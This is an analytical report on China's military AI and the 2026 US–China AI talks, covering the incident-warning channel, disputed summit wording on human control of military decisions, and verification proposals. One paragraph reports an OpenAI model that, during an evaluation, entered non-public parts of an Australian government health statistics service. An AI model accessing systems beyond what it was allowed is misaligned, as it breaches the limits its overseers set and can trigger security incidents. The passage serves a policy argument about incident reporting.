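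US Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, told a defence conference in December that AI was entering China's targeting networks "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds probably sees intelligence that the public doesn't, but he also votes on military budgets and gave no figures. The experts in Euronews' *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) were more cautious and said the extent of China's military AI remained unclear. The public evidence supports Rounds's claim that China is adding AI to its targeting networks more than his claim about how fast this is happening.

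### Human control in words and in practice

Five days after CCTV's report on the strike planner, a journalist asked defence ministry spokesman Chen Xi how the armed forces would carry out Xi Jinping's July speech on modernization. According to Xinhua's text of 7 August, Chen promised to "speed up the effective supply of advanced combat power" and "gradually build an intelligentized military system". He tied the faster pace to combat power in general, so his statement confirms the direction of policy but does not announce a faster timetable for AI. RT en Español's headline, which said China was accelerating the integration of AI into its forces, therefore went too far. Chen did not mention human control, which his colleague Jiang had demanded in March.

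China has published principles on human control of military AI, but no detailed rules are publicly known. Its 2025 white paper gives people "ultimate responsibility", and PLA Daily endorses keeping a human in the loop. Neither specifies which officer must approve a target recommended by software, how much evidence that officer must see, or whether a changed plan needs fresh approval. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is also vague, but it is public, so outsiders can see when it changes.

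The PLA and its press describe individual systems in ways that are consistent with the principles. In their accounts, commanders decide whether to accept the strike planner's proposals, pilots receive recommendations about refuelling, and a crew operated the GJ-11. None of these systems would fall under the ban that China proposed in Geneva, which covers only lethal weapons that nobody can stop, so on this evidence Chinese diplomats are keeping their word.

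Jiang's criticism of the United States is harder to reconcile with the strike planner. He objected to AI having excessive influence on war decisions, and software that ranks hundreds of targets and divides them among the attackers has about as much influence as Maven. Chinese officials could reply that the United States used Maven to kill people in a war China considers illegal, while the PLA has used its planner in exercises. That difference is real, but it concerns the war rather than the software. The PLA built the planner for war, and in a war over Taiwan its commanders would be under the same pressure to approve targets quickly.

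Outsiders would also find it much harder to learn whether they gave in to that pressure. Most of what is known about hasty review in Gaza came from officers who talked to reporters, and an American court order revealed how little Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's use of Claude. A Chinese officer who told a journalist about 20-second approvals would risk prison, and Chinese courts are unlikely to publish the PLA's dealings with DeepSeek.

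## 2026: the Trump–Xi summits and the agreement on human involvement

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and planned to meet again in December. Their meetings revived the official AI talks that had lapsed after 2024 and produced an agreement that the two countries would warn each other of AI incidents. After the November meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. China's official summary of that meeting does not mention military decisions.

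### From Beijing in May to New York in September

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, discussed the decision in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), more than two years after the previous official talks.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the governments could not simply reopen the Geneva channel, because even the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it was gone after the administration changed in Washington. Both sides had called the 2024 talks constructive, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but the talks lapsed, so similar praise in 2026 is poor evidence that the new dialogue will last.

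Chinese specialists did not expect much. In June the newsletter AI Safety in China summarized the views of a Tsinghua scholar who thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic. She proposed narrower projects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises on AI-related risks, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. The governments took up the proposal on incident communication in September.

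Before the September talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials worried that the United States might not be regulating its most advanced models enough. He thought both governments wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders. These concerns were mainly about what commercial models might do, and much less about how armies choose targets.

Defence Minister Dong Jun addressed the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, on 16 September. Delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions attended. According to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026), he called for more dialogue as rivalries over AI and outer space intensify, and for major powers to play a bigger part in security. Dong outranks the ministry spokesman who warned of a *Terminator* future in March, and foreign officers were in his audience, but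 a call for dialogue commits China to much less than a promise about weapons would.

Economic officials, not defence ministers, held the next talks. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is about trade except for one sentence on AI. Chinese state radio later called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026).

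Putting AI under trade was practical because these officials already met to negotiate over tariffs, but it meant that nobody named in Xinhua's report had authority over weapons. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng can agree to set up a telephone line, but they could not settle who approves a strike without their defence ministries.

Bessent said after the New York talks that the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Beijing Daily reported that a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 24 September to confirm this. China confirmed it in its list of summit outcomes on 26 September.

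### The Washington texts, line by line

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi service. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included several sentences on AI. China published its own list of outcomes the next day.

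Each government issued its list separately, so Kelly and colleagues were still right that there was no formal agreement. But the passages on AI are nearly identical, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both passages in English.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
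| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence", with no agreement on a new name |

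The differences in status and date are small. Both governments referred to a "next" exchange, so both apparently counted the New York talks as the first. The passages do not mention weapons or human control, even though Xi had raised human control with Trump.

The two governments gave different accounts of the new name for artificial intelligence. The White House stated that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording and that the parties could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus". The offer to seek consensus implies that Xi had not already accepted the term. China Military Online carried the reply in Chinese, with the same polite refusal to adopt the term.

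Xinhua's later coverage is consistent with this. In its Chinese summary of the November meeting, Xinhua reported that Trump wants cooperation on "super intelligence" (超级智能), but used "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) for Xi's remarks.

Trump uses "superintelligence" as another name for AI, so the two texts probably cover the same technology. But most specialists reserve the term for systems that far exceed human abilities, and few would apply it to a program that schedules tanker aircraft. A government could use this narrower definition to keep such a program out of the talks.

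China's list, which the state broadcaster CCTV published as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), has eight points. AI is the seventh, between cooperation against drugs and a loan of pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The third, on Iran, covers only Iran's promise not to develop nuclear weapons and a shared objection to tolls on international waterways. The list includes nothing from the defence ministry's March warning about military AI.

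After the eight points, the Chinese text adds that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported that both governments would speed up work on military crisis communications. The Chinese text does not link this memorandum to the AI incident channel.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the new arrangement looked more American than Chinese because it dealt only with safety and warnings. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied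 that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly.

Guo did not say whether China's position was changing. The reporter's premise was only partly right, because the Tsinghua scholar had asked for incident communication in June. A bilateral communication line also suits both governments because they can set one up without settling their larger dispute. China can present it as a supplement to the UN, and the United States can support it without accepting global rules.

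### What would count as an incident

Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan. The fact sheet sets no threshold for alerts. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. In November Bessent described the line as a way to give prompt notice of a serious incident involving either country's models, which leaves "serious" undefined. By 17 November neither government had said who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

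Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline could be used for any emergency, but an official who wants to use the AI channel first has to decide that AI is involved, and nobody may know that in the early hours of a cyberattack.

A recent accident illustrates the problem. In June 2026, during an OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the model had entered a similar Chinese service, American officials might not have reported it, because access to health statistics hardly threatens national security. Chinese officials would have seen an intruder operating from an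 American company's computers and could easily have taken it for espionage.

The Tsinghua scholar warned in June that one side could misread a malfunction as a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes. He wrote that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to warn each other and a common understanding of how to respond. In the hypothetical case, a quick call could help a great deal, but only if OpenAI had noticed the problem and told the American government.

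It is less clear which channel would handle a military accident, such as a Chinese drone swarm losing contact with its operator and flying towards an American destroyer. The AI channel came out of talks between economic officials, and Bessent says it is about models. The promised military memorandum seems a better fit, but the Chinese text describes its subject only as crisis communication and prevention. Unless the governments settle this in advance, officers could lose time deciding which line to use.

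Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue on AI that draws on the experience of those talks. They argue that such talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and see some value in taking part.

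The maritime meetings are also a precedent for such talks breaking down. China cut them off, along with other military contacts, over Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly and colleagues are right that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, but China has stopped talking just when relations were worst.

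Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested to EconoTimes that the United States and China start modestly, with limited exchanges of technical information that would not reveal sensitive details. These exchanges might help officials recognize a malfunction without requiring either side to disclose anything about its weapons.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, nine days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent described his hopes for the dialogue to an audience in New York. He expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither subject. Bessent's phrase covers every use of AI, and the wording became more specifically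 military only after Shenzhen.

American controls on AI chips still caused friction. On 16 November the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The chip controls had been among China's main complaints in Geneva in 2024. In Shenzhen, the leaders held hands and briefly hugged but did not resolve the chip dispute, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

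Trump and Xi met on the afternoon of 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua published the official Chinese summary, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the same afternoon. It attributes one sentence on AI to Xi, who said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

That sentence gives Xi's view of what the countries should do and does not mention armed forces, weapons or military decisions. A separate paragraph reports that both sides agreed the meeting had been constructive and that they would draw up an action plan for their relationship. The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), also reports the agreement on an action plan. China Military Online posted the Chinese summary two minutes after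 Xinhua and added nothing about military AI.

Bessent described the agreement on CNBC the next day, after returning from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

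Bessent's three versions differ in scope, since "any military decisions" covers far more than launching a major operation. A careful negotiator would have to choose one, but Bessent was speaking in a television interview and may have been paraphrasing a short exchange between the presidents rather than a text officials had drafted.

Trump described the result differently, telling reporters at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on common safety rules for AI, according to Sputnik. He did not mention military decisions in the remarks Sputnik quoted. The White House published a fact sheet on the trip that day, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), but Reuters cited Bessent's interview for the military agreement, not the fact sheet.

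### Whether Beijing has confirmed it

China's summary of the meeting does not confirm Bessent's wording, but Xinhua published it the day before he spoke, so it isn't a denial either. No Chinese official is known to have adopted or rejected his version since. The wording is therefore an American account of a private conversation, unlike the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments affirmed publicly.

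Bessent's account is plausible. Chinese officials have long called for human control of military AI, so Xi could have agreed to a sentence like Bessent's without changing policy. Bessent was also right about the incident channel, which he announced several days before China confirmed it.

The dispute over "super intelligence" is a reason for caution. In September the White House announced an agreement on the name, but China did not confirm it. An American official may again have described a polite response as an agreement, especially as Bessent was presenting the result as one of the trip's major achievements.

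Xinhua's summary mentioned drugs, illegal migrants and telephone fraud, so lack of space does not explain China's silence. Chinese officials may think that Xi's general sentence already covers military decisions and see no need to repeat the point in American terms. They may also have wanted to avoid a specific promise that would lead to questions about the PLA's own systems. A simpler possible explanation is that Trump's side cared more about this part of the conversation. The published text is consistent with all three explanations.

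Later coverage made the agreement sound firmer. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, omitted the attribution to Bessent and changed "involved" to "in charge", which is a much stronger requirement. The article's longer title added the caveat that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

China could settle the question with one sentence from a spokesman. A sentence in the planned action plan would be better, because both governments would have to agree on the wording.

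### The November round, Geneva and Miami

It is unclear whether the two governments held the second round of AI talks they had promised for November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the AI talks in New York, both attended the Shenzhen meeting, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. They could have held a second round on the sidelines, or the governments could have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Xinhua's summary of the leaders' meeting does not mention a separate round.

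Without a record of the round, nobody outside the two governments can say who took part, or whether any were military officers. The Chinese participants Xinhua named at the leaders' meeting were Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming, all civilians. The list ends with "and others", so an officer may also have attended. An officer's presence would matter more in the dialogue itself, where someone would have to explain what the PLA means by human control.

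The members of the UN convention on conventional weapons were also due to hold their review conference, which takes place about every five years, in Geneva in November. It was supposed to receive the work of the expert group on autonomous weapons. The United States and China could each block a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and any new protocol would bind only the countries that chose to join it. The expert group deals with autonomous weapons, while the Shenzhen conversation, as Bessent described it, was about military decisions more broadly.

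Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to Reuters, their unfinished business there includes tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of their tariff truce. Reuters does not list military AI. The summit is unlikely to produce wider rules on AI because, as Stan reported, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern it. Trump and Xi could still issue a separate statement without the other members' approval.

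## How China's public and military messages affect the chances of an agreement

An agreement on military AI could be a single sentence about human control, a set of procedures for accidents, or a limit on how armies use AI. Trump and Xi may already have agreed on such a sentence in Shenzhen. Neither government has offered a limit that would clearly stop its own forces from using AI to pick targets. Most practical ideas are about procedures, and many come from unofficial talks between scholars and former officials. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of such talks since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the talks' survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust."

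### Shared words about human control

Both governments say people must control military AI, and some scholars think this makes an agreement easier to negotiate. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler make the American case in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They call military AI the "most tractable" AI issue between the two countries because both want to avoid unintended escalation. They see more conflict on other AI issues, since American and Chinese companies compete for the same markets and distrust left over from COVID-19 complicates talks about misuse.

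Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to build on the 2024 promise in Lima that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. He would extend it to Britain, France and Russia and make it more specific through shared methods of assessing risk, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China. He considers a ban on all AI in nuclear command unrealistic and does not ask for one.

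The Lima promise is the best evidence for this view. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China made it after months of reported resistance to any nuclear arms talks. China therefore accepted wording on human control while broader arms control was stalled.

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy in Biden's National Security Council, doubts that the nuclear precedent will lead to other agreements on military AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability where the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Requiring a human decision on nuclear use takes away nothing an army wants, whereas careful review slows ordinary strikes.

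The record since Lima favours McGuire's view. China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but as CNAS acknowledges, the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed. In September 2026 the governments agreed on a new warning line for AI incidents, but the published texts did not mention weapons. If China confirms Bessent's account of Shenzhen, shared language will have led to another promise, but it has not yet changed what officers have to do.

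### Accusations of dominance

In March, Jiang Bin, the defence ministry's spokesman, condemned the pursuit of "absolute military dominance", in the words of the ministry's English version. Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, explains why such accusations might make an agreement less likely. Her essay appears in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of short essays by members of the unofficial US–China dialogue. Xiao describes a security dilemma, in which each country arms itself out of fear and frightens the other into doing the same. She thinks suspicion about motives has left the two governments very little room to cooperate on AI.

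Her examples are mostly American, such as export controls and the stated aim of "winning the AI race". But her reasoning also applies when a Chinese ministry portrays American AI as a tool of domination. McGuire, for instance, already believes China enters AI talks mainly to catch up with the United States, and Jiang's statement gives him no reason to reconsider.

China's foreign ministry has used much the same argument against Americans. On 14 September a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about calls by American AI executives to slow the technology down. According to China Military Online, Guo replied that threat narratives and confrontation only disrupt the global governance of AI. His criticism would also apply to Jiang's warning of a *Terminator* future.

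Still, the accusation did not stop the two governments from talking. Two months after Jiang's statement, Xi and Trump agreed to start an AI dialogue, and China left Jiang's complaints out of its summit texts. Stokes and Remler argue that talks are a good place to deliver firm messages, so harsh words are not a reason to avoid talks.

American officials also give Chinese listeners reason for resentment. In May, Bessent said the two countries would discuss guardrails "because the Chinese are substantially behind us", according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). AsiaOne reported that in the November interview in which he announced the military agreement, he also said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese officer who suspected Washington of wanting permanent superiority would take both remarks as confirmation. Presidents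 can ignore such remarks for the sake of a summit, but they probably do more damage among the officials who must decide whether to show a rival how their army tests its weapons.

### Why limit something that wins wars?

McGuire's view of nuclear weapons as a special case suggests that limits on other military uses of AI may be harder to agree on. If PLA Daily is right that AI will give armies the advantage in future wars, a government that accepts limits on it risks defeat. McGuire adds that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their lead, and that they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

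China's military press now writes more about AI. Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo, counted 967 PLA Daily articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems in 2018, and 2,513 in 2025. He also discusses a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who think China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may also want decision-support software to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Leaders who hope for this would be especially reluctant to limit decision support, the kind of AI that mattered most in Gaza and Iran.

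But Lim also found that the number of PLA Daily articles explicitly leaving the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander rose from 45 to 153 over the same years, from just under 5 per cent of the AI articles to about 6 per cent. He found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with software. His method relies on keywords and an official newspaper, so the counts reflect the PLA's public messages rather than officers' private views. Even so, China would not contradict its own military press by accepting a rule that a person must decide.

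A belief that AI wins wars also matters much more for some agreements than for others. Suppose both militaries promise to spend at least ten minutes reviewing each target. Either could strike faster by cheating, so each has a reason to cheat and to expect the other to do so. Now suppose they promise to report within an hour when one of their unmanned ships malfunctions near the other's fleet. A military loses little by keeping this promise even if the other breaks it, and staying silent would make its accident more likely to look like an attack. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who also wrote for Sisson's collection, calls for "no-regrets" measures of this kind.

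An agreement may become more necessary as AI speeds up military operations. An essay on the website China-US Focus argues that rapid AI-enabled decisions and joint strikes would make any confrontation between Chinese and American forces more intense.

McGuire doubts that Chinese leaders feel this need. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into setting up a hotline and signing a partial nuclear test ban, and China's leaders have not been through a similar crisis. He may be right about how they feel, but they agreed to the AI incident channel without one.

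### What each rule would cover

Sun comes closest to arguing that ambiguity lets both governments sign without changing anything. He writes that asserting human control is not enough, because in many systems the person supposedly in or on the loop provides only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". If that role counts as human control, an army can promise human control without changing its practices.

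Applying the rules to three hypothetical attacks shows how much the ambiguity matters. In the first, an officer approves a list of 200 targets that software has drawn up. In the second, a commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit, with orders to attack air-defence vehicles in a ten-kilometre square for one hour. In the third, software launches nuclear missiles by itself when sensors report an attack.

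| Case | China's definition of a banned weapon | Jiang's demands | Bessent's Shenzhen wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves an AI-made target list | Does not apply: the software carries no warhead and a person takes part | Object only if AI's influence is "excessive" | Allows it, because the officer is involved |
| Loitering munition chooses vehicles within an area | Does not apply: the weapon is selective and does not learn | Unclear: launching it may or may not count as control | "Any military decisions" may forbid it; "major military actions" does not |
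| Software launches nuclear missiles | Probably does not apply, unless the software learns | Forbid it | Forbids it |

China's definition covers none of the three cases because a weapon has to meet all five of its criteria. The automatic nuclear launch meets three of them, since it is lethal, nobody intervenes and nobody can recall the missiles. It fails the other two because the missiles have fixed targets and the software does not need to learn. This gap is striking in a proposal to ban killer robots, but it has little practical importance because the Lima promise rules out such a launch.

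Only Jiang's demands might restrict the officer with the list. If the officer spends 18 seconds on each target, AI surely has too much influence. At 20 minutes per target, reviewing the list would take more than eight working days, and the officer would have time to disagree with the software. Jiang did not say where the limit lies between these two. Whether his demands would restrict the loitering munition depends on what he meant by human control. The commander chooses the area, the time and the type of target, but not which vehicle the drone hits.

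Bessent's wording implies that AI makes military decisions, and he asks only that humans be involved in them. Read literally, "any military decisions" would require a person to approve each vehicle the munition attacks, which would forbid a kind of weapon that armies already use. His narrower phrase, "major military actions", would not apply to a single munition. A launch of 500 might count as major, but the person who ordered it would already meet the requirement for human involvement.

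The two newer rules therefore clearly forbid only the nuclear launch, which neither government is known to want. This is good evidence for the ambiguity argument.

Vague promises can still be useful if somebody makes them specific later. Stokes and Remler want working-level experts to settle what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and to begin similar talks on conventional weapons. Xiao values the Lima promise as proof that the two countries can agree on matters of survival despite their rivalry. But no working-level talks are known to have taken place in the two years since Lima, and leaders who have already taken credit for a promise have less reason to spend time on the details.

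A rule would affect the officer only if it specified a number or a procedure. Chinese and European experts came closer to such a rule in four unofficial meetings in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) reports their concern that high-speed automated decisions could cause misjudgement or escalation, and recommends slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages. An agreement could, for example, require the officer to open the evidence behind each target, and a second officer to check any target within 500 metres of a school. Such a rule would affect commanders on both sides, because both armies want AI largely for its speed.

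### Why outsiders cannot see human approval

Even with a precise rule, neither government could easily tell whether the other was obeying it. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but a missile in flight looks the same whether an officer studied its target for 20 minutes or 20 seconds. According to Kahl, the same software may run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI is very hard to tell from one that doesn't. Inspectors could take a drone apart to check its software, but that software could be changed after they left.

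Records would help a little. A targeting system could log who approved each target, which files they opened and how long they took. But the army under inspection would supply the log and could leave things out. A complete log would also reveal what its intelligence services knew about each target, and Kahl expects such fears of espionage to discourage governments from making agreements. Even a log showing that an officer spent 20 minutes on a target would not prove that the officer had thought about the decision, since they could have left the file open without reading it.

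Sun wants human control to be "demonstrable", and an army could at least test it for itself. During an exercise, the staff could hide 40 false entries in a list of 1,000 targets, such as a fuel truck labelled as a missile launcher. If officers caught 36 of them, they would be reviewing the list properly rather than rubber-stamping it. But an enemy could learn from the result how well decoys work, so neither army is likely to share it. They could more safely share the design of the test.

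McGuire concludes that an agreement that meaningfully constrained China's AI would be impossible to verify and that China would probably break it. Stokes and Remler take the worry about compliance seriously, citing China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal. Kahl accepts that verifiable agreements on military AI may be hard to devise, but he thinks the two countries can still make accidents and misunderstandings less likely.

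### What the two militaries could exchange instead

Sisson's collection begins with how to decide which dangers to address first. There is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-related military crisis is, so ranking dangers by probability does not work well. Sun would start with systems already in use or close to deployment, while watching for newer ones that might suddenly become important. On that basis, decision-support systems and drones should come early.

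Doctrine would be the easiest thing to exchange, and China could start by publishing rules on who must approve a target that software recommends. Sun has suggested a structure for such rules that would keep people in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. Some reconnaissance and supply systems could eventually run without constant supervision, as long as people could trace afterwards what the systems had done. Armies do not always follow their doctrine in war, but each side could check the other's exercises against its published doctrine and ask about any differences.

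Kahl proposes that the two militaries exchange testing principles and descriptions of their test procedures, but not code. This could help in a case examined at the China–Europe meetings, in which decision-support software mistakes a civilian vessel for a military one. Each navy could explain whether it tests recognition software on fishing boats at night and in fog, and what error rate would lead it to withdraw the software. Sun proposes that militaries log errors by type and effect, and report regularly on failures that nobody can explain. Outsiders could not confirm every answer, but they could learn something from an evasive one. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the official dialogue's planned exchanges on advanced models, and military testers could use the same format.

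The two sides need to agree on what to report before they can exchange useful incident notices. Kahl wants a joint list of types of failure and shared definitions that separate accidental or unauthorized damage from intentional damage. Stokes and Remler suggest that such notices might cover an AI system that launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or a collision between the two countries' autonomous ships. The government responsible would call either one an accident, even if it had acted on purpose. Sun therefore wants crisis channels to include technical ways of telling a real failure from a hostile act. After a collision, for example, the government responsible might hand over its ship's navigation data for the previous hour. Kahl also worries about forged messages, so he suggests agreed methods of verifying texts and voices, and a promise by both sides not to use AI to imitate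 each other's official communications.

China can send Washington an incident notice about a stray drone only if the PLA unit operating it reports the incident to its superiors, and Lim thinks Xi's purges discourage honest reporting. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued rules that warned against "fabricated training results". The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared in PLA Daily 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. But Lim found no article that connected the pressure of the purges with bad data for military AI. If an officer hid a malfunction out of fear, officials in Beijing might deny it to the Americans without knowing it had happened.

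Rules on military exercises are the easiest to check. If China announced that 200 drones would practise swarm attacks off its coast on a certain morning, American satellites and ships could see whether they did. Kahl suggests giving this kind of notice before exercises and reporting the safety lessons afterwards. He also proposes requiring a person to authorize any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime, for instance when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft or one ship shadows another. This rule would also cover AI-enabled drones.

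Nobody could confirm that a person was in control of a drone during an uneventful encounter, and if the drone opened fire, a person might have authorized it. But neither military gains much from letting a drone decide to shoot in peacetime, so neither has much reason to cheat. Of these measures, this pledge comes closest to defining "human control" for conventional weapons, and it would apply where American and Chinese forces regularly meet.

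### Chips, the UN and the Treasury

Disputes that are not mainly about weapons also affect whether the governments adopt any of these measures. McGuire wants to tighten chip controls while keeping them out of the talks. Before the May summit, he estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI, and argued that a gap of 18 or 24 months would frighten China into negotiating seriously and keeping its word. Xiao says Beijing sees the controls as an effort to contain China and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress. The PLA's reaction to the Iran war is evidence against McGuire's theory, because American AI made Chinese military writers want to build faster.

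The chip dispute has not stopped the leaders from meeting. By the May summit Washington had eased some controls, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. It tightened others three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which still went ahead. The dispute is more likely to disrupt technical exchanges. According to the newsletter, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging incident reports and methods of evaluating models, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review systems that the United States designs alone. If Chinese engineers suspect that their answers about testing will help American officials decide which chips to block, they will say as little as possible.

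American resistance to global AI governance is a bigger obstacle to Sun's plan to bring the nuclear promise into UN frameworks than to the measures Kahl proposes, because two navies can exchange exercise notices without the UN. The resistance also gives China a convenient way to hold back, since its diplomats can answer awkward American requests by saying the matter belongs in the UN.

Both governments have resisted limits on AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted Xi's call at the White House for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs, but ten days earlier China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow down frontier AI. Trump later told CBS that he did not "mind guardrails", as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

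The choice of economic officials to lead the talks probably matters more. Bessent's possible topics include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). These are serious dangers, but an agreement on them would not affect how officers use AI-supported target lists. Even the unofficial dialogue had similar priorities when more than 40 participants met in Munich in February, with an agenda that covered loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, and nuclear and biological security (CISS, 2026).

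Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between technical experts from government agencies. They would share information without bargaining and discuss red lines only after building some trust. For military AI, some of those experts would have to come from the armed forces.

Stokes and Remler wanted the presidents to assign the subject to the newly revived talks between the two militaries. It is unclear who would lead the Chinese side. In August Lim noted that the PLA's Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, had no chief. The only officer left on the Central Military Commission alongside Xi was a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. In September the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. It would be a natural place for exercise notices and a peacetime pledge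 on weapons, but the PLA would need to send someone with the authority to negotiate them.
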